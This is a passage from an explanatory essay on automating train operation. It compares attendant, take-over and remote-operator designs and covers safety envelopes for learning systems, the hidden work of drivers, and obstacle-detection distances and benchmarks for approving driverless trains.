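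French researchers have begun to apply these ideas to trains. Gadmer, Pacaux-Lemoine and Richard (2021), in *Human-Automation*, use a cooperation model to define which information and functions a remote driver and the driving equipment should share, and feed the results of one design phase into the next. *Maintenance of the Autonomous Train* more ambitiously treats the train as a "peer" that can request help from maintenance staff to reach its objectives. That work consists of initial models and an unfinished augmented-reality implementation.

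### A redesigned job at the front of the train

The most cautious collaborative design keeps someone at the front of the train and changes that person's job. A railway could keep the GoA2 driver's duties and add equipment to monitor the driver's alertness, although *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) notes that sun glare, reflections and sudden changes of light interfere with camera-based measurement in a cab.

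JR Kyushu, the Japanese railway that runs the Kashii line at GoA2.5, has changed the job more radically by removing driving from it. The line is about 25 km long and has 16 stations and 46 level crossings, according to Fukuoka Now, a local news site. From the end of 2020, a licensed driver supervised the automatic trains in passenger service. In March 2024, JR Kyushu began replacing these drivers with attendants who need no driving licence.

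Japan's transport ministry sets out the attendant's role in MLIT's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ* (2022). The attendant cannot drive at all, because only the equipment may do so. On a rural line with simple train protection, a journey goes roughly as follows:

1. At the station, the attendant closes the doors, checks the signal and that it is safe to leave, and enters the command to depart.
2. ATO drives to the next station while the attendant watches the track.
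3. If the attendant sees an obstacle or an emergency signal, or notices an odd noise or violent shaking, the attendant presses the emergency stop.
4. If the train has stopped in a tunnel or on a bridge, where evacuation would be difficult, the controller can tell the attendant to enter a restart command. ATO then moves the train to a better place.
5. If the train has missed its stopping point, ATO can creep into position after a similar command, or the railway sends out a driver.

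The attendant can also enter a temporary speed limit, but only if the train is standing still and the controller confirms the limit. The attendant may stop the train on personal judgement, but needs instructions from the control room to move it again after an emergency stop.

The person at the front also allows the railway to keep cheaper signalling. *Introduction of Automatic Train Operation system in JAPAN* (Hiraguri and Fujita, 2022) explains that more than 90% of Japan's train protection is of a type that updates a train only when it passes a beacon. Replacing it with continuous protection would be very expensive. However, beacon-based protection does not check a train's speed as it starts from a standstill, and it may not alert a moving train when a signal ahead suddenly changes to stop.

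The engineers closed the first gap by adding beacons and building an ATO that supervises speed from zero. They had to make it fail-safe because it shares safety functions that railways normally leave to ATP. The attendant's emergency stop helps with the second gap. Before passenger service, the team ran 2,500 km of tests with 1,000 station stops to tune the driving and stopping accuracy.

JR Kyushu plans to extend the arrangement to parts of two busier routes, the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines, by late 2027, at a cost of about ¥3 billion. According to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations*, licensed drivers will again supervise the trains at first. The expansion suggests that the company is satisfied with the Kashii line, though a railway short of drivers would have reason to expand even if the results were only adequate. The design still relies on someone who mostly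 watches.

### An attendant who can take over

The attendants on London's Docklands Light Railway (DLR), called Passenger Service Agents, have many duties besides watching. None of the 45 stations has dedicated staff, according to TfL's *More accessible journeys for DLR customers*, although revenue inspectors and police patrol the network. The agent is therefore the only employee a passenger can expect to find.

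When a DLR train breaks down, the agent goes to the front, opens a concealed set of controls and drives by hand. Mike Warwicker, an agent interviewed by FitzGerald in *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator*, also drives trains to and from the depot. This routine is valuable because it gives agents regular practice at a skill they would otherwise need only in an emergency. On the Kashii line, the railway may have to send a driver because the attendant is not qualified to drive.

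An incident on 30 October 2007 tested the arrangement. A train left West India Quay with passengers but without its agent, ran to the next station, Westferry, and stopped at the platform, where passengers could get off. An agent joined it there, and it went on to Bank. Londonist (2007) published the railway's statement that passengers were never in danger and that the control centre can take control of any train.

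The incident is good evidence that the train did not need its agent for a routine trip between two stations. Nothing else went wrong on the way, so it is little evidence that the train never needs one. It also exposed a design weakness, because the equipment let the train leave without the agent. If the agent is the fallback for a breakdown, the equipment should keep the train from leaving until the agent is on board.

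### A train that calls a remote operator

Brandenburger's preferred design moves the human fallback from the train to a remote train operator. The equipment drives the train and continually checks that conditions are within its limits, such as that ATP is available, the position estimate is good enough and the sensors are working. If conditions fall outside those limits, the equipment slows or stops the train and alerts the operator, who finds out what has happened and then lets the automatic system continue, drives the train remotely or sends someone to it. Europe's Rail's *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2023) gives the remote driver much the same purpose, which is to resolve situations that would otherwise leave a driverless train blocking the track.

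A Dutch trial tested most of these pieces on a real railway. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a passenger train fitted with automatic driving, cameras, laser sensors and a remote-driving link to a control centre in Utrecht. Between June and September 2025, the train made 49 runs at GoA4 between Hengelo and Enschede, among other traffic but without passengers. The runs totalled about 392 km and took under ten hours.

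The collision-avoidance software divided the view ahead into zones. The train stopped for a person on or very near the track, but only slowed down for someone in the outer protection zone. If the perception equipment developed a fault, the train applied its full service brake and stayed stopped until the equipment recovered. Brandenburger's design requires this kind of self-checking, and it worked for the faults the team tested.

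The trial provides less evidence for the harder part of his proposal. A safety driver rode on every run, the weather was mostly good, and the team left most degraded modes and failures for later work. Those modes and failures are why a railway would want a remote operator. No passenger main line yet relies on this design in regular service, so there is less evidence for it than for either kind of attendant.

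### Who does what about an object on the track

The Dutch train carried most of its sensors on board. With distributed intelligence, a train also uses information from the trackside, other trains and the control room. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (Thiyagarajan, Le Maguet and colleagues, 2023) describes how this might work on European main lines. It starts from 59 possible situations and describes 21 in detail, including livestock on the line, flooding, a broken rail and a fire on an embankment.

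Their fire example has a trackside detector or a passing train report the fire, an incident manager coordinate the measures, and an operations manager deal with traffic along the affected track. An approaching train and its remote driver each have their own response. The same roles can handle an object on the track:

| Moment | Who or what senses | Who decides | Who acts | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
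| A detector reports an object | Trackside equipment | Incident manager | Operations manager restricts or closes the track | A controller can impose a stricter limit |
| The train approaches | On-board cameras and laser sensors | On-board software, by preset rules | ATO brakes the train | ATP brakes harder if the train would pass its limit |
| The train stands before the object | Remote operator, through the cameras | Remote operator and operations manager together | Remote operator, or staff sent to the place | Either one can refuse to let the train move |
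| The train restarts | On-board equipment and remote operator | Operations manager gives permission | ATO, or the remote operator at low speed | ATP, the remote operator and the controller can all stop it |

Trackside sensing gives trains more time to stop. Suppose a detector reports an object 2 km ahead of a train running at 125 km/h, the line speed between Hengelo and Enschede. With a two-second delay and braking at 0.7 metres per second squared, the train needs about 930 metres to stop. That leaves 1,070 metres, or about 31 seconds, for the message to travel from the detector to the brakes. The cameras in the Dutch yard tests would have detected a person much too late for a train at that speed.

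Thirty-one seconds is plenty of time for a computer to react, but not for a controller to notice an alarm, open a camera picture, judge the object and order a stop. A sensible design would therefore restrict the train automatically and bring in the controller afterwards. Thiyagarajan and colleagues similarly distinguish "reflexive" reactions, which the train performs immediately, from "evaluated" ones, which depend on the kind of incident. They also pay particular attention to people beyond the train's line of sight, which they consider very important for proving that the whole system is safe.

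The vetoes in the table are deliberately unequal. Any one of several people or devices can stop the train, but restarting it requires agreement. If no one is on board, the people who must agree know less about what is happening around the train than a driver would.

More sensors also mean more false alarms, as Copenhagen found with its platform detectors. A remote operator who can see the camera image may clear a false alarm quickly, but by then the train has already braked, and on a busy line the trains behind it may have too.

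### Fixed limits around learning systems

An arrangement like this mixes equipment that follows fixed rules with equipment that learns, so its designers need a way to keep the learning parts from causing an accident. In *A Vision of Intelligent Train Control* (2022), Flammini, De Donato and colleagues propose using ATP as a "safety envelope" around those parts. ATO, the "doer", may use machine learning to save energy, improve comfort or run trains closer together. ATP, the "checker", blocks any action that would take the train outside a defined range of safe states and brings the train to a safe state.

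This division greatly reduces what an assessor has to prove. The assessor must show that ATP will correct a dangerous speed, but not that the learning system will choose a good speed in every situation. A poor choice then wastes time or electricity. Railways already have much of the necessary equipment because they have kept ATP separate from ATO for decades.

But ATP does not detect people on the track. If a learning system misses someone, the train may hit them while travelling at a permitted speed and well within its movement authority. The envelope is also weakest in some of Brandenburger's hard cases, such as the loss of full ATP protection.

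Flammini and colleagues describe four "grades of intelligence" for train control. The lowest uses little or no AI. At the second grade, a railway can run a learning system for automatic train operation under conventional automatic train protection (ATP). Or it can use learned obstacle and signal recognition to assist a driver or as a low-speed back-up where ATP is unavailable. At the third grade, learning systems take part in both driving and protection, but engineers train them once and then leave them unchanged. At the fourth, the systems continue to learn in service.

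The safety envelope works as described only while ATP follows fixed rules. From the third grade of automation on, part of ATP is also a learning system, so something else has to check it. Flammini and colleagues accept that such a railway would need well-defined certification and continuous monitoring. Their proposal is strong for learning systems that decide how fast to drive, but much less complete for those that identify what is on the track.

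### When the equipment misses its own limits

A similar problem could undermine trains that rely on calling a remote operator for help. A train can stop when a camera fails, because the fault is easy to detect. If the camera works but the software classifies a crouching person as a shadow with high confidence, the operator receives no call, and making the train stop is much harder.

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, explain that good test results can conceal this because developers usually report average performance, which may hide rare situations where a system consistently does badly. For example, a detector might recognise people correctly in 99,900 of 100,000 test images. If the 100 failures are scattered at random, the railway can estimate the risk fairly well. But if all 100 images show people standing at a tunnel mouth in low sun,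 the detector may fail every time at one place while its average is still 99.9%.

Designers can leave less to the detector's judgement by setting outside limits, such as a maximum speed for each level of visibility, one of the situations Thiyagarajan and colleagues describe. They can also use two detectors that work on different principles and call the operator when the results disagree. If each misses one person in 100 and the errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 10,000 cases. But heavy snow could affect both at once, which would make the real figure much worse.

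The German KI-LOK project uses mathematical proof to verify the logic that controls the train, and a separate program to check the output of the AI perception system while it is running (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*). Its demonstrator feeds real AI output into a simulated train to look for weaknesses in both the AI and the checker. The team tested the approach on signal recognition, a comparatively favourable case because engineers know in advance what a signal looks like. They would have much less information of this kind for building a checker for fallen branches or people.

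Calling a person may not solve the problem either, because a human check is worth much less if the person depends on the same poor sensor data as the train. In a related Dutch trial, remote drivers managed all the tasks in good conditions but had trouble confirming the signal aspect that the perception system proposed. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (2026) attributes this to the limits of the installed sensors. Collaborative design can still cope with many limits that engineers can specify and measure, but no trial has shown that a train can discover all of them itself.

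### Who has the last word

Critics also worry that the person and the machine will each leave a task to the other, or will act against each other. The risk depends on how closely they share control. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019), a paper on human-machine control, uses "shared control" only for a person and a machine that perform one task through the same input, such as a car's steering wheel. It uses "cooperative control" more broadly, to include work in which the two may take on different subtasks. Most railway designs are cooperative in this wider sense. On the Kashii line, for example, the ATO drives while the attendant watches, so they never compete for the same handle.

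Handovers are more difficult. A remote operator who takes over a train has to know whether ATO has released control, what speed and route are permitted, and who may order the train to stop. When Europe's railways and suppliers reviewed the specifications for GoA3 and GoA4, they were still seeking a common position on some of these basics, including the handover between remote driving and automatic operation and the roles of the trackside organisations (Europe's Rail, *ATO GoA34 Specifications review documentation*, 2025). The 2021 collision in Kuala Lumpur showed how dangerous a move can be when a driver takes over a train that the control system no longer detects.

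The usual answer is to specify authority in the design, so that only one party controls each function at a time and everyone can see which one. Japan's rules for attendants do this quite strictly. Brandenburger adds that whoever performs an action should also be responsible for it wherever possible, which many current supervisory jobs make difficult.

Assistance software can make it unclear who has authority, even without a formal handover. Michel, Richard and Berdal (2024), in *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver*, have left AI advice out of their French remote-driving desk for now, partly because operators may trust it too much or too little. An operator who follows every suggestion still has formal control but has stopped exercising it. Leaving the advice out avoids that, but gives the operator less help interpreting a difficult picture.

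### Whether collaboration is only a stage

Supporters of substitution can argue that cooperation is needed only until the machines are good enough, since many of its advocates expect it to end. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues call the autonomous train "still the final objective", and Michel and colleagues describe remote control as an intermediate step before full automation. Fukuoka Now reported that JR Kyushu aims to run trains with no staff in future.

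The Kashii line partly supports the criticism. Its attendant needs less training than a driver and cannot take over when the equipment fails. A sceptic could reasonably describe this as replacing the driver with a lookout, especially since the company says it made the change because drivers are hard to recruit.

JR East, which runs railways in and around Tokyo, has published a schedule for automation that also ends with fewer staff. railf.jp's *JR東日本，2030年代中ごろに山手線と上越新幹線でドライバレス運転（GOA3）を実現へ* (2026) describes the plan for the Yamanote line, a busy 34.5 km loop. The company intends to introduce ATO around 2028, run trains with only a driver by about 2030, and move to GoA3 around 2035. The attendant, who will no longer have to ride at the front, will then operate equipment, make announcements, work with controllers during disruption and guide evacuations. JR East hopes eventually to reach GoA4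 on some conventional lines.

Railways will not necessarily all follow the same path. The DLR opened in 1987 and still puts an agent on every train, long after other metros showed that they could run without one. Even a train with no staff on board still requires people and machines to cooperate. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues give two purposes for remote driving, one of which is to recover an autonomous train after something has gone wrong. Railways will need this as long as their trains can break down.

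The objection is right about what many railways intend, but it does not address how they should design operations during the transition. Under JR East's plan, trains on the Yamanote line will have a supervising driver for about five years and then an attendant for an unspecified period. These staff will have to handle faults and evacuations, whether or not the company expects to need them in the long run.

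## What a machine must take over from the driver

The case for removing drivers is based on the view that their job is mostly speed control, which automatic train operation (ATO) already handles well. It doesn't establish how much else a driver does.

### Hidden work on the Helsinki metro

Helsinki once planned to run its metro at GoA4 by the end of 2014. In response, Hannu Karvonen of VTT, a Finnish research centre, and colleagues studied what the drivers contributed and published the results in *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011). They interviewed 12 people: three drivers, four traffic controllers and five who did both jobs. They then rode in the cab with four drivers on ordinary shifts. Each driver completed the first full run in silence so that the researchers could watch without interfering, then answered questions on later runs. Finally, the researchers showed the participants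 photographs and video from the cab and asked them to explain what was happening.

The team identified 19 subtasks and grouped them into operating the train, looking after passengers, watching events outside and dealing with exceptional situations. Only six involve operating the train. Much of the rest is noticing things. Participants could look at a photograph of a platform and pick out the people who needed watching, such as children, drunk passengers or someone standing too near the edge. One participant described a driver making an emergency stop when a truck fell from a bridge onto the track. Drivers also knew that certain alarms were false because those alarms always came up at the same places on the line.

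Some of this work is not hard to automate. A database could record where false alarms occur. Drivers in Helsinki looked in the mirror for a trapped wrist or ankle because the train doors would not reopen once the gap had narrowed to 10 centimetres. Better door sensors could probably detect a trapped limb at least as well. Hidden work matters mainly because engineers won't design a replacement for work they don't know about.

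The team also counted 1,527 incidents of 11 kinds from 2006 to 2010, and Karvonen (2019) reprints the counts in *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems*. The incidents included 621 pulls of an emergency handle, 269 door faults and 205 cases of people on the track without permission. About 89% of the incidents were of kinds that required the driver to act. The rest were faults in the signalling, the points or the remote control equipment, which controllers handled.

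The driver's task in these incidents was often simple, so the incidents are a weaker argument for drivers than they first appear. In such cases the driver was useful largely because they were already on the train. For most faults on the train, the driver called maintenance. About 90% of the handle pulls were mischief or children's mistakes, after which the driver checked the track and reset the handle, and the disruption lasted three to ten minutes.

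Karvonen and colleagues conclude that only the handling of the train itself could pass to computers without deeper thought. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), an earlier paper on the same research, acknowledges that the transport company picked the participants. The drivers also had reason to dislike a plan that would abolish their profession, so their account of what they do in the cab is more reliable than their predictions about a metro without them. Helsinki has not yet tested those predictions. Kaupunkiliikenne's *Improving metro capacity and reliability* describes the city's current proposal as semi-automated operation with trains 120 seconds apart. Full automation would probably require further investment in the central tunnels and all the underground stations.

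### Faults on Swedish main lines

Main-line drivers have to handle more problems alone than metro drivers, who are rarely far from a station. On a main line, the nearest colleague may be an hour away.

*Challenges of replacing train drivers in driverless and unattended railway mainline systems* (Jansson, Olsson and Fröidh, 2023) uses Swedish delay logs, in which train dispatchers describe what caused each disruption. It identifies six kinds of driver action from recurring themes in the descriptions: detecting an abnormality, reporting it, inspecting it, adjusting something, managing passengers and responding to train orders. Detection was the most common, according to *Challenges with Driverless and Unattended Train Operations* (Jansson, 2023), the thesis that includes the study.

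The researchers then considered who would be responsible for each kind of action at each Grade of Automation. For example, an attendant on a GoA3 train could walk back to look at a smoking axle, while a GoA4 railway would have to send someone. The standard scale puts all of these actions under the single heading of dealing with disruption. *Challenges with driverless and unattended train operations* (2023), a summary from Jansson's university, KTH, proposes a revised scale that covers more of the driver's roles.

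The same three researchers used dispatchers' descriptions to work out how drivers notice that something is wrong. *The use of human senses by train drivers to detect abnormalities* reports that drivers use sight most, but also hearing, smell and touch, including what they feel through the seat and floor. A driver might feel a damaged wheel as a regular knock, or smell a brake that has failed to release. Engineers can fit microphones, vibration sensors and smoke detectors, but Jansson thinks the harder part is processing all the data to judge the fault accurately. For example, a burning smell may come from the train's brakes or from a farmer's bonfire, and each needs a different response.

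Trackside sensors already detect some faults, typically ones such as overheated bearings, but the driver has to respond to the alarm. Jansson found that freight trains were ten times more likely than passenger trains to set off an alarm, and that alarms were more frequent in colder regions in winter. A long freight train in northern Sweden in winter is therefore a poor first candidate for running with nobody on board, even though it carries no passengers and meets little other traffic.

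### What observation and delay logs can show

Observation is good at finding work that leaves no written record, such as a Helsinki driver glancing at a child on the platform. But four drivers on ordinary shifts are unlikely to meet a fire or a derailment, so the researchers had to rely on interviews for rare events. People remember an incident like the truck that fell from the bridge better than the many times they passed a bridge and nothing happened.

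Delay logs cover far more trains and include rare events, but they leave out whatever caused no delay. Dispatchers don't record when a driver hears an odd noise and correctly decides that it's harmless, or fails to notice a fault that never causes trouble. The descriptions are also second-hand, since the dispatcher was not on the train.

Under both methods, drivers tend to get credit for being present. The only employee on a train will detect most of the faults that anyone detects, whether or not a sensor could have detected them sooner. The logs are therefore good evidence of how much a railway currently depends on its drivers, but poor evidence of how well those drivers perform. Measuring performance requires a count of all the faults and obstacles a driver could have noticed, including the ones the driver missed.

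### Possible substitutes

Even so, the two bodies of research provide a fairly good list of what needs replacing. For each main function, the table lists equipment that could perform it and people elsewhere who could help.

| Driver's function | Technical substitute | Relocated human substitute | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control speed | ATO under ATP | Remote driver, usually at low speed | Movement after ATP has failed, unusually slippery rails |
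| Follow signals and orders | ETCS messages, or cameras that read lineside signals | Controller who enters or relays orders | Spoken or written instructions that the software cannot interpret |
| See obstacles | Cameras, laser sensors and radar | Remote operator who checks the picture | Objects out of range, around a curve or hard to recognise |
| Warn people on the track | Automatic horn | Usually too slow to help | People the sensors miss |
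| Notice a collision | Impact and vibration sensors | Controller who receives the alarm | Light impacts, and what the train has hit |
| Notice faults by sound, feel or smell | Microphones, vibration sensors, heat and smoke detectors | Maintenance staff who monitor the data | Weak signs that make sense only in combination |
| Inspect the train | On-board cameras and trackside sensors | Technician who travels to the train | Hidden parts, and the wait on remote lines |
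| Fix small faults | Automatic restart of equipment | Technician, or a controller for electronic faults | Mechanical faults far from a depot |
| Look after passengers | Recorded announcements | Controller by intercom, then mobile staff | The first minutes of an emergency |
| Report hazards beside the line | Cameras on passing trains | Track inspectors | Hazards that the designers did not anticipate |

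The original claim is true of speed control, the driver's task that machines can take over most completely. For tasks further down the table, equipment can usually collect the information, but someone still has to interpret it or go to the train.

One task a machine must take over is noticing collisions, which drivers often feel without having to look. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* describes equipment meant to detect these impacts, which the researchers tried out on a test track belonging to the German freight operator Havelländische Eisenbahn. Such a detector has to distinguish hitting a body or a branch from the jolts of ordinary points and rail joints. If it misses an impact, the train may leave an injured person behind and continue with damaged brakes. If it is too sensitive, the train will stop unnecessarily on rough track.

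### How far ahead a train must see

Most research on replacing the driver's senses concerns obstacles on the track. The software must first identify which of several tracks its train will take. It must then detect objects, estimate their distance and determine whether each one is in the train's path or about to enter it. This can be hard to predict, since a person walking towards a level crossing may stop or may step in front of the train. Finally, the software must choose between sounding the horn, slowing down and making an emergency stop.

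The software has to do all of this before the object is closer than the train's stopping distance. Ignoring any delay before braking, that distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. At 0.8 metres per second squared, a train needs 77 metres to stop from 40 km/h, about 480 metres from 100 km/h and about 1.2 kilometres from 160 km/h, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. Each second of delay adds 11 metres at 40 km/h and 44 metres at 160 km/h.

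An ordinary camera captures little detail at the longest of these distances. If its image is 2,048 pixels wide and covers an angle of 40 degrees, a person half a metre wide spans about six pixels at 240 metres and only about one at 1.2 kilometres. A longer lens helps, but it covers less of the scene and has to be aimed along the track as it curves. Laser sensors measure distance directly, though they receive fewer reflections from distant objects, and radar works better in fog but gives a coarser picture. Designers combine these sensors because they fail in different conditions, but none of them can detect an obstacle hidden behind a hill.

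In the European shunting-yard trials, the equipment consistently detected people at 50 to 70 metres, which is not quite enough distance to stop from 40 km/h.

### What drivers can see

Human drivers can't reliably see 1.2 kilometres ahead either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects earlier measurements from several countries. Tagiew and Balaji work at the research centre of Germany's Federal Railway Authority.

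| What the driver had to see | Source of the data | Distance at detection |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | German field tests | 400 m (median) |
| Car | German field tests | 300 m (median) |
| Person | German field tests | 240 m (median) |
| Person or car at night | German field tests | Under 60 m (median) |
| Adult-sized figure, good visibility | Russian field tests | 323 m (mean), range 147–600 m |
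| Child-sized figure, good visibility | Russian field tests | 186 m (mean), range 106–320 m |
| Fallen tree, at 50–70 km/h | Japanese accident statistics | 60 m (median), range 50–130 m |
| Fallen rock, at 20–120 km/h | Japanese accident statistics | 30 m (median), range 7–100 m |

The Japanese figures probably make drivers look worse than they are, since a driver who sees a rock in time to stop doesn't appear in accident statistics. If the participants in the field tests knew they were looking for something, their results are probably better than drivers would achieve in normal service.

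The German median for a person is 240 metres. If a train is travelling at 160 km/h at that distance, and the driver brakes at once and the brakes respond immediately, it will still be travelling at about 144 km/h when it reaches the person. From 100 km/h, it will arrive at about 71 km/h. It can stop in time only from below roughly 70 km/h, and any reaction time lowers that limit. The horn may achieve more than the brakes at high speed, because 240 metres gives the person more than five seconds to get off the track.

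Tagiew and Balaji cite a statistical analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. It found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), but only 12% in all conditions. That is still too many to ignore, but it also means that a railway with attentive drivers accepts many collisions that nobody in the cab could prevent.

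The standard for a machine is in dispute because a train can need more distance to stop than the distance at which its driver can see a person. A regulator could require the machine to see as far as the train needs to stop, which at 160 km/h is about five times as far as the driver in the German tests typically saw a person. Or the regulator could accept a machine that sees no further than a driver, which would predictably fail to prevent some deaths. Railways already accept this limit with human drivers.

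### Measuring drivers for approval

European law provides a formal way to make the comparison. Regulation 402/2013, which sets out how railways assess the risk of a technical change, allows an applicant to show that a risk is acceptable by following codes of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The second method requires a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use, has similar functions and interfaces, and works under similar conditions. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver can serve as that reference for obstacle detection.

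The reported consensus is that a colour camera is similar to the human eye for the purpose of comparing a machine's safety with a driver's. A camera system would then need only a fairly simple comparison for each function it takes over. Laser sensors and radar are less similar to the eye, so developers who use them would have to show at least the same level of safety by another route. The legal path is therefore simplest for the sensor most like an eye, even though other sensors could outperform the eye at night or in fog.

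Comparing a machine with a driver also requires data on how well drivers perform, and there is little of it. Railways don't readily publish records of human error. Researchers must also choose what to measure. The distance at which a driver detects an object means little if the object appears suddenly, the time left before impact depends heavily on speed, and measuring reaction time requires knowing exactly when the object came into view.

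Tagiew and Balaji present 711 reactions from 43 qualified drivers in two German simulators, at the Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center. The drivers travelled along straight track at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and had to sound the horn when they saw a cube. The cubes were orange or brown, measured 90 or 180 centimetres across, and appeared about 800 metres ahead. The orange resembled the colour of German railway safety jackets. The researchers also varied the train protection system because some systems make drivers look down at the desk more often.

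Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues (2023), in *When Something Is in the Way*, had already analysed the reactions of the 25 drivers at the German Aerospace Center. The median reaction time was 1.45 seconds for large cubes and 4.91 seconds for small ones. Colour mattered less, with 2.0 seconds for orange and 2.54 for brown. Drivers also reacted much sooner at high speed, after 1.77 seconds at 160 km/h compared with 8.08 seconds at 40 km/h. But the train covered a similar distance in that time, about 80 metres at the higher speed and 90 at the lower. Drivers may have reacted once the cube looked large enough. The effect of the protection system was unclear.

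These experiments test a narrow skill. Wasle and colleagues also showed videos from the simulator to 70 people who were not train drivers, and their median times were similar to the drivers', at 1.53 seconds for large cubes and 4.33 for small ones. Among the drivers, years of experience made little difference. Spotting a brightly coloured cube on straight track seems to depend more on eyesight and attention than on anything a driver learns at work. On a real journey, a driver has to decide whether a shape beside the track is a bush or a child, and needs experience of the route to know where children tend to be.

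The cleaned dataset and the project report do not give the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether, which is a more serious gap for approval. Fast reactions offer limited reassurance if a driver fails to react one time in 20. Cogan and Milius (2024) analysed drivers' reaction times with survival analysis, which estimates the chance at each moment that a driver who has not yet reacted will do so. This method can handle trials with no reaction if researchers record them. Tagiew and Balaji suggest recovering the misses from the raw data or running more experiments.

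The drivers in the simulator also met several obstacles in about half an hour. Most working drivers meet far fewer, and long uneventful shifts tire them. The measurements probably show drivers close to their best, so they set a high target for a machine and overstate how well drivers perform on ordinary shifts.

### Signals, route knowledge and training data

A driverless train on a line without radio signalling also has to read the signals beside the track. According to British driver handbooks, a driver should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it. At 125 mph, about 55 metres per second, a train covers 220 to 440 metres in that time.

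In *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, researchers at the University of York describe a quick test of whether existing data would support this. They used OSDaR23, a public set of labelled railway images and sensor readings, with YOLOv11, a widely available object detector. When they tried the result on their own pictures of green signals, taken from 400 metres away on a British main line, it produced no valid detection.

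The York team calls this a minimal check, and it can't support a general conclusion about cameras. OSDaR23 focuses more on tracks, obstacles and distances than on remote signals, some of its images have low resolution, and British signals differ from those in the German data. A developer with a longer lens and thousands of pictures of British signals would probably do much better. The result is better evidence that developers who rely on public railway datasets may not have the examples they need.

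The York researchers also note that OSDaR23 and RailSem19, another public dataset, contain views from the front of a train but lack information that drivers use all the time, such as signal states and timetables. Two of the eight railway professionals interviewed for *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025) said that a driver must know the positions of signals, level crossings and stations kilometres in advance. Learning a new route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam.

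*Milestone Determination* includes an experiment in giving software some of this context. The program predicts the next control input, such as more power or more braking, by choosing the input I with the highest value of

P(I) × ∏ P(o | I)^w

Here P(I) is how likely the input I is in general, and P(o | I) is how likely each observation o, such as the speed or the signal limit, would be if that input were right. The weight w depends on what the train is doing. When the train is cruising, the speed limit gets a large weight and acceleration a small one. When it needs to slow down, acceleration becomes important too.

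The team tested this on 25 simulated runs between Swalwell Junction and Newcastle. While the train was cruising, the weights raised accuracy from 65–75% to about 80%, and adding the previous control input raised it to about 90%. However, a railway professional had set the weights by hand for that one route, and the simulator always had the train's exact position. The experiment supports the claim that route knowledge helps, but it gives little evidence on whether a camera could recognise the landmarks.

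### Proving that a learned detector is good enough

A machine-learned detector can fail because its training images contained too few people in dark coats or none in snow, so an assessor has to examine the training data as well as the software.

The required performance determines how much data a developer needs. As a rule of thumb, if a detector finds the person in every one of n independent trials, an assessor can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A thousand consecutive video frames of the same person count as much closer to one trial than to a thousand. The developer also needs separate evidence for darkness, rain, curves and other conditions in which the detector might behave differently. Tagiew and Balaji point out that without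 clear targets nobody can decide how large the datasets should be or what they will cost.

Developers will rarely be able to demonstrate the lowest miss rates by testing alone, so they also need to argue that the design is safe. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that explains how the design controls the hazards in each situation and set of conditions. Its examples come mainly from road vehicles, so a railway would have to adapt them. A railway's safety case might combine tests of the detector with a lower speed limit in fog, a second sensor of a different type, and fences where people often cross.

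Obstacle detection is easier to prove for low-speed trains. A train at 40 km/h can stop within 77 metres, so its developer only has to show that detection works over a short range, where test data are easy to collect. At 160 km/h, the system must detect people so far away that they occupy only a pixel or two in the image. A claim that a railway has "solved" obstacle detection is therefore of little use unless it specifies the train's speed.

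### Which driver a machine should match

Wasle and colleagues argue that safety requirements should follow human performance. That requires deciding which driver to use as the reference. An average is the easiest figure to take from an experiment, and the public already travels with average drivers, so a machine that performed equally well would leave the railway no more dangerous. A stricter rule could also keep out equipment that prevents other accidents.

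It matters in practice whether a machine must match a driver's average or best performance. In the Russian tests, drivers detected an adult-sized figure at 323 metres on average and at 600 metres at best. A train at 100 km/h needs about 480 metres to stop. A machine that matched the average would not stop in time, while one that matched the best result would have about four seconds to spare before it had to brake.

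Supporters of using a good driver as the benchmark, rather than an average one, can argue that railways already expect more than average performance from people, since they select drivers, test their eyesight and dismiss the careless ones. A machine is also likely to run on many trains, so a weakness in its design will recur across the whole fleet, whereas one driver's mistake affects one train. However, "good" is hard to define, and no actual driver would meet a standard based on the best result anyone has achieved in a simulator.

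A benchmark based on average performance can hide a weakness. A system with thermal cameras might beat drivers overall because it sees far better at night, yet recognise children less reliably by day and make the railway more dangerous near a school. Comparing the system with drivers separately in each condition would reveal this weakness, but would require many more tests.

Under the whole-system approach, the test is whether the railway as a whole would kill or injure fewer people, rather than how well the machine sees. The count would cover all causes of harm, including signals passed at danger, collisions at crossings and evacuations. This fits the legal option of explicit risk estimation. A railway could make up for a weaker detector with fences or lower speeds, and the assessment would include the driver's work after a collision, which reaction-time tests leave out.

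Hunter and colleagues' interviewees mostly saw safety this way, as a product of drivers, signallers, guards, track and rules together. One mentioned the derailment at Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train ran onto debris and a drain that should have prevented the accident was defective. A sharper lookout from the cab would probably not have helped. The same interviewee argued that closing a railway is also risky, because some passengers will drive instead. The researchers recruited all eight interviewees through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, so the interviewees' caution about removing drivers is unsurprising, but their view of safety could equally support automation if it reduced accidents overall.

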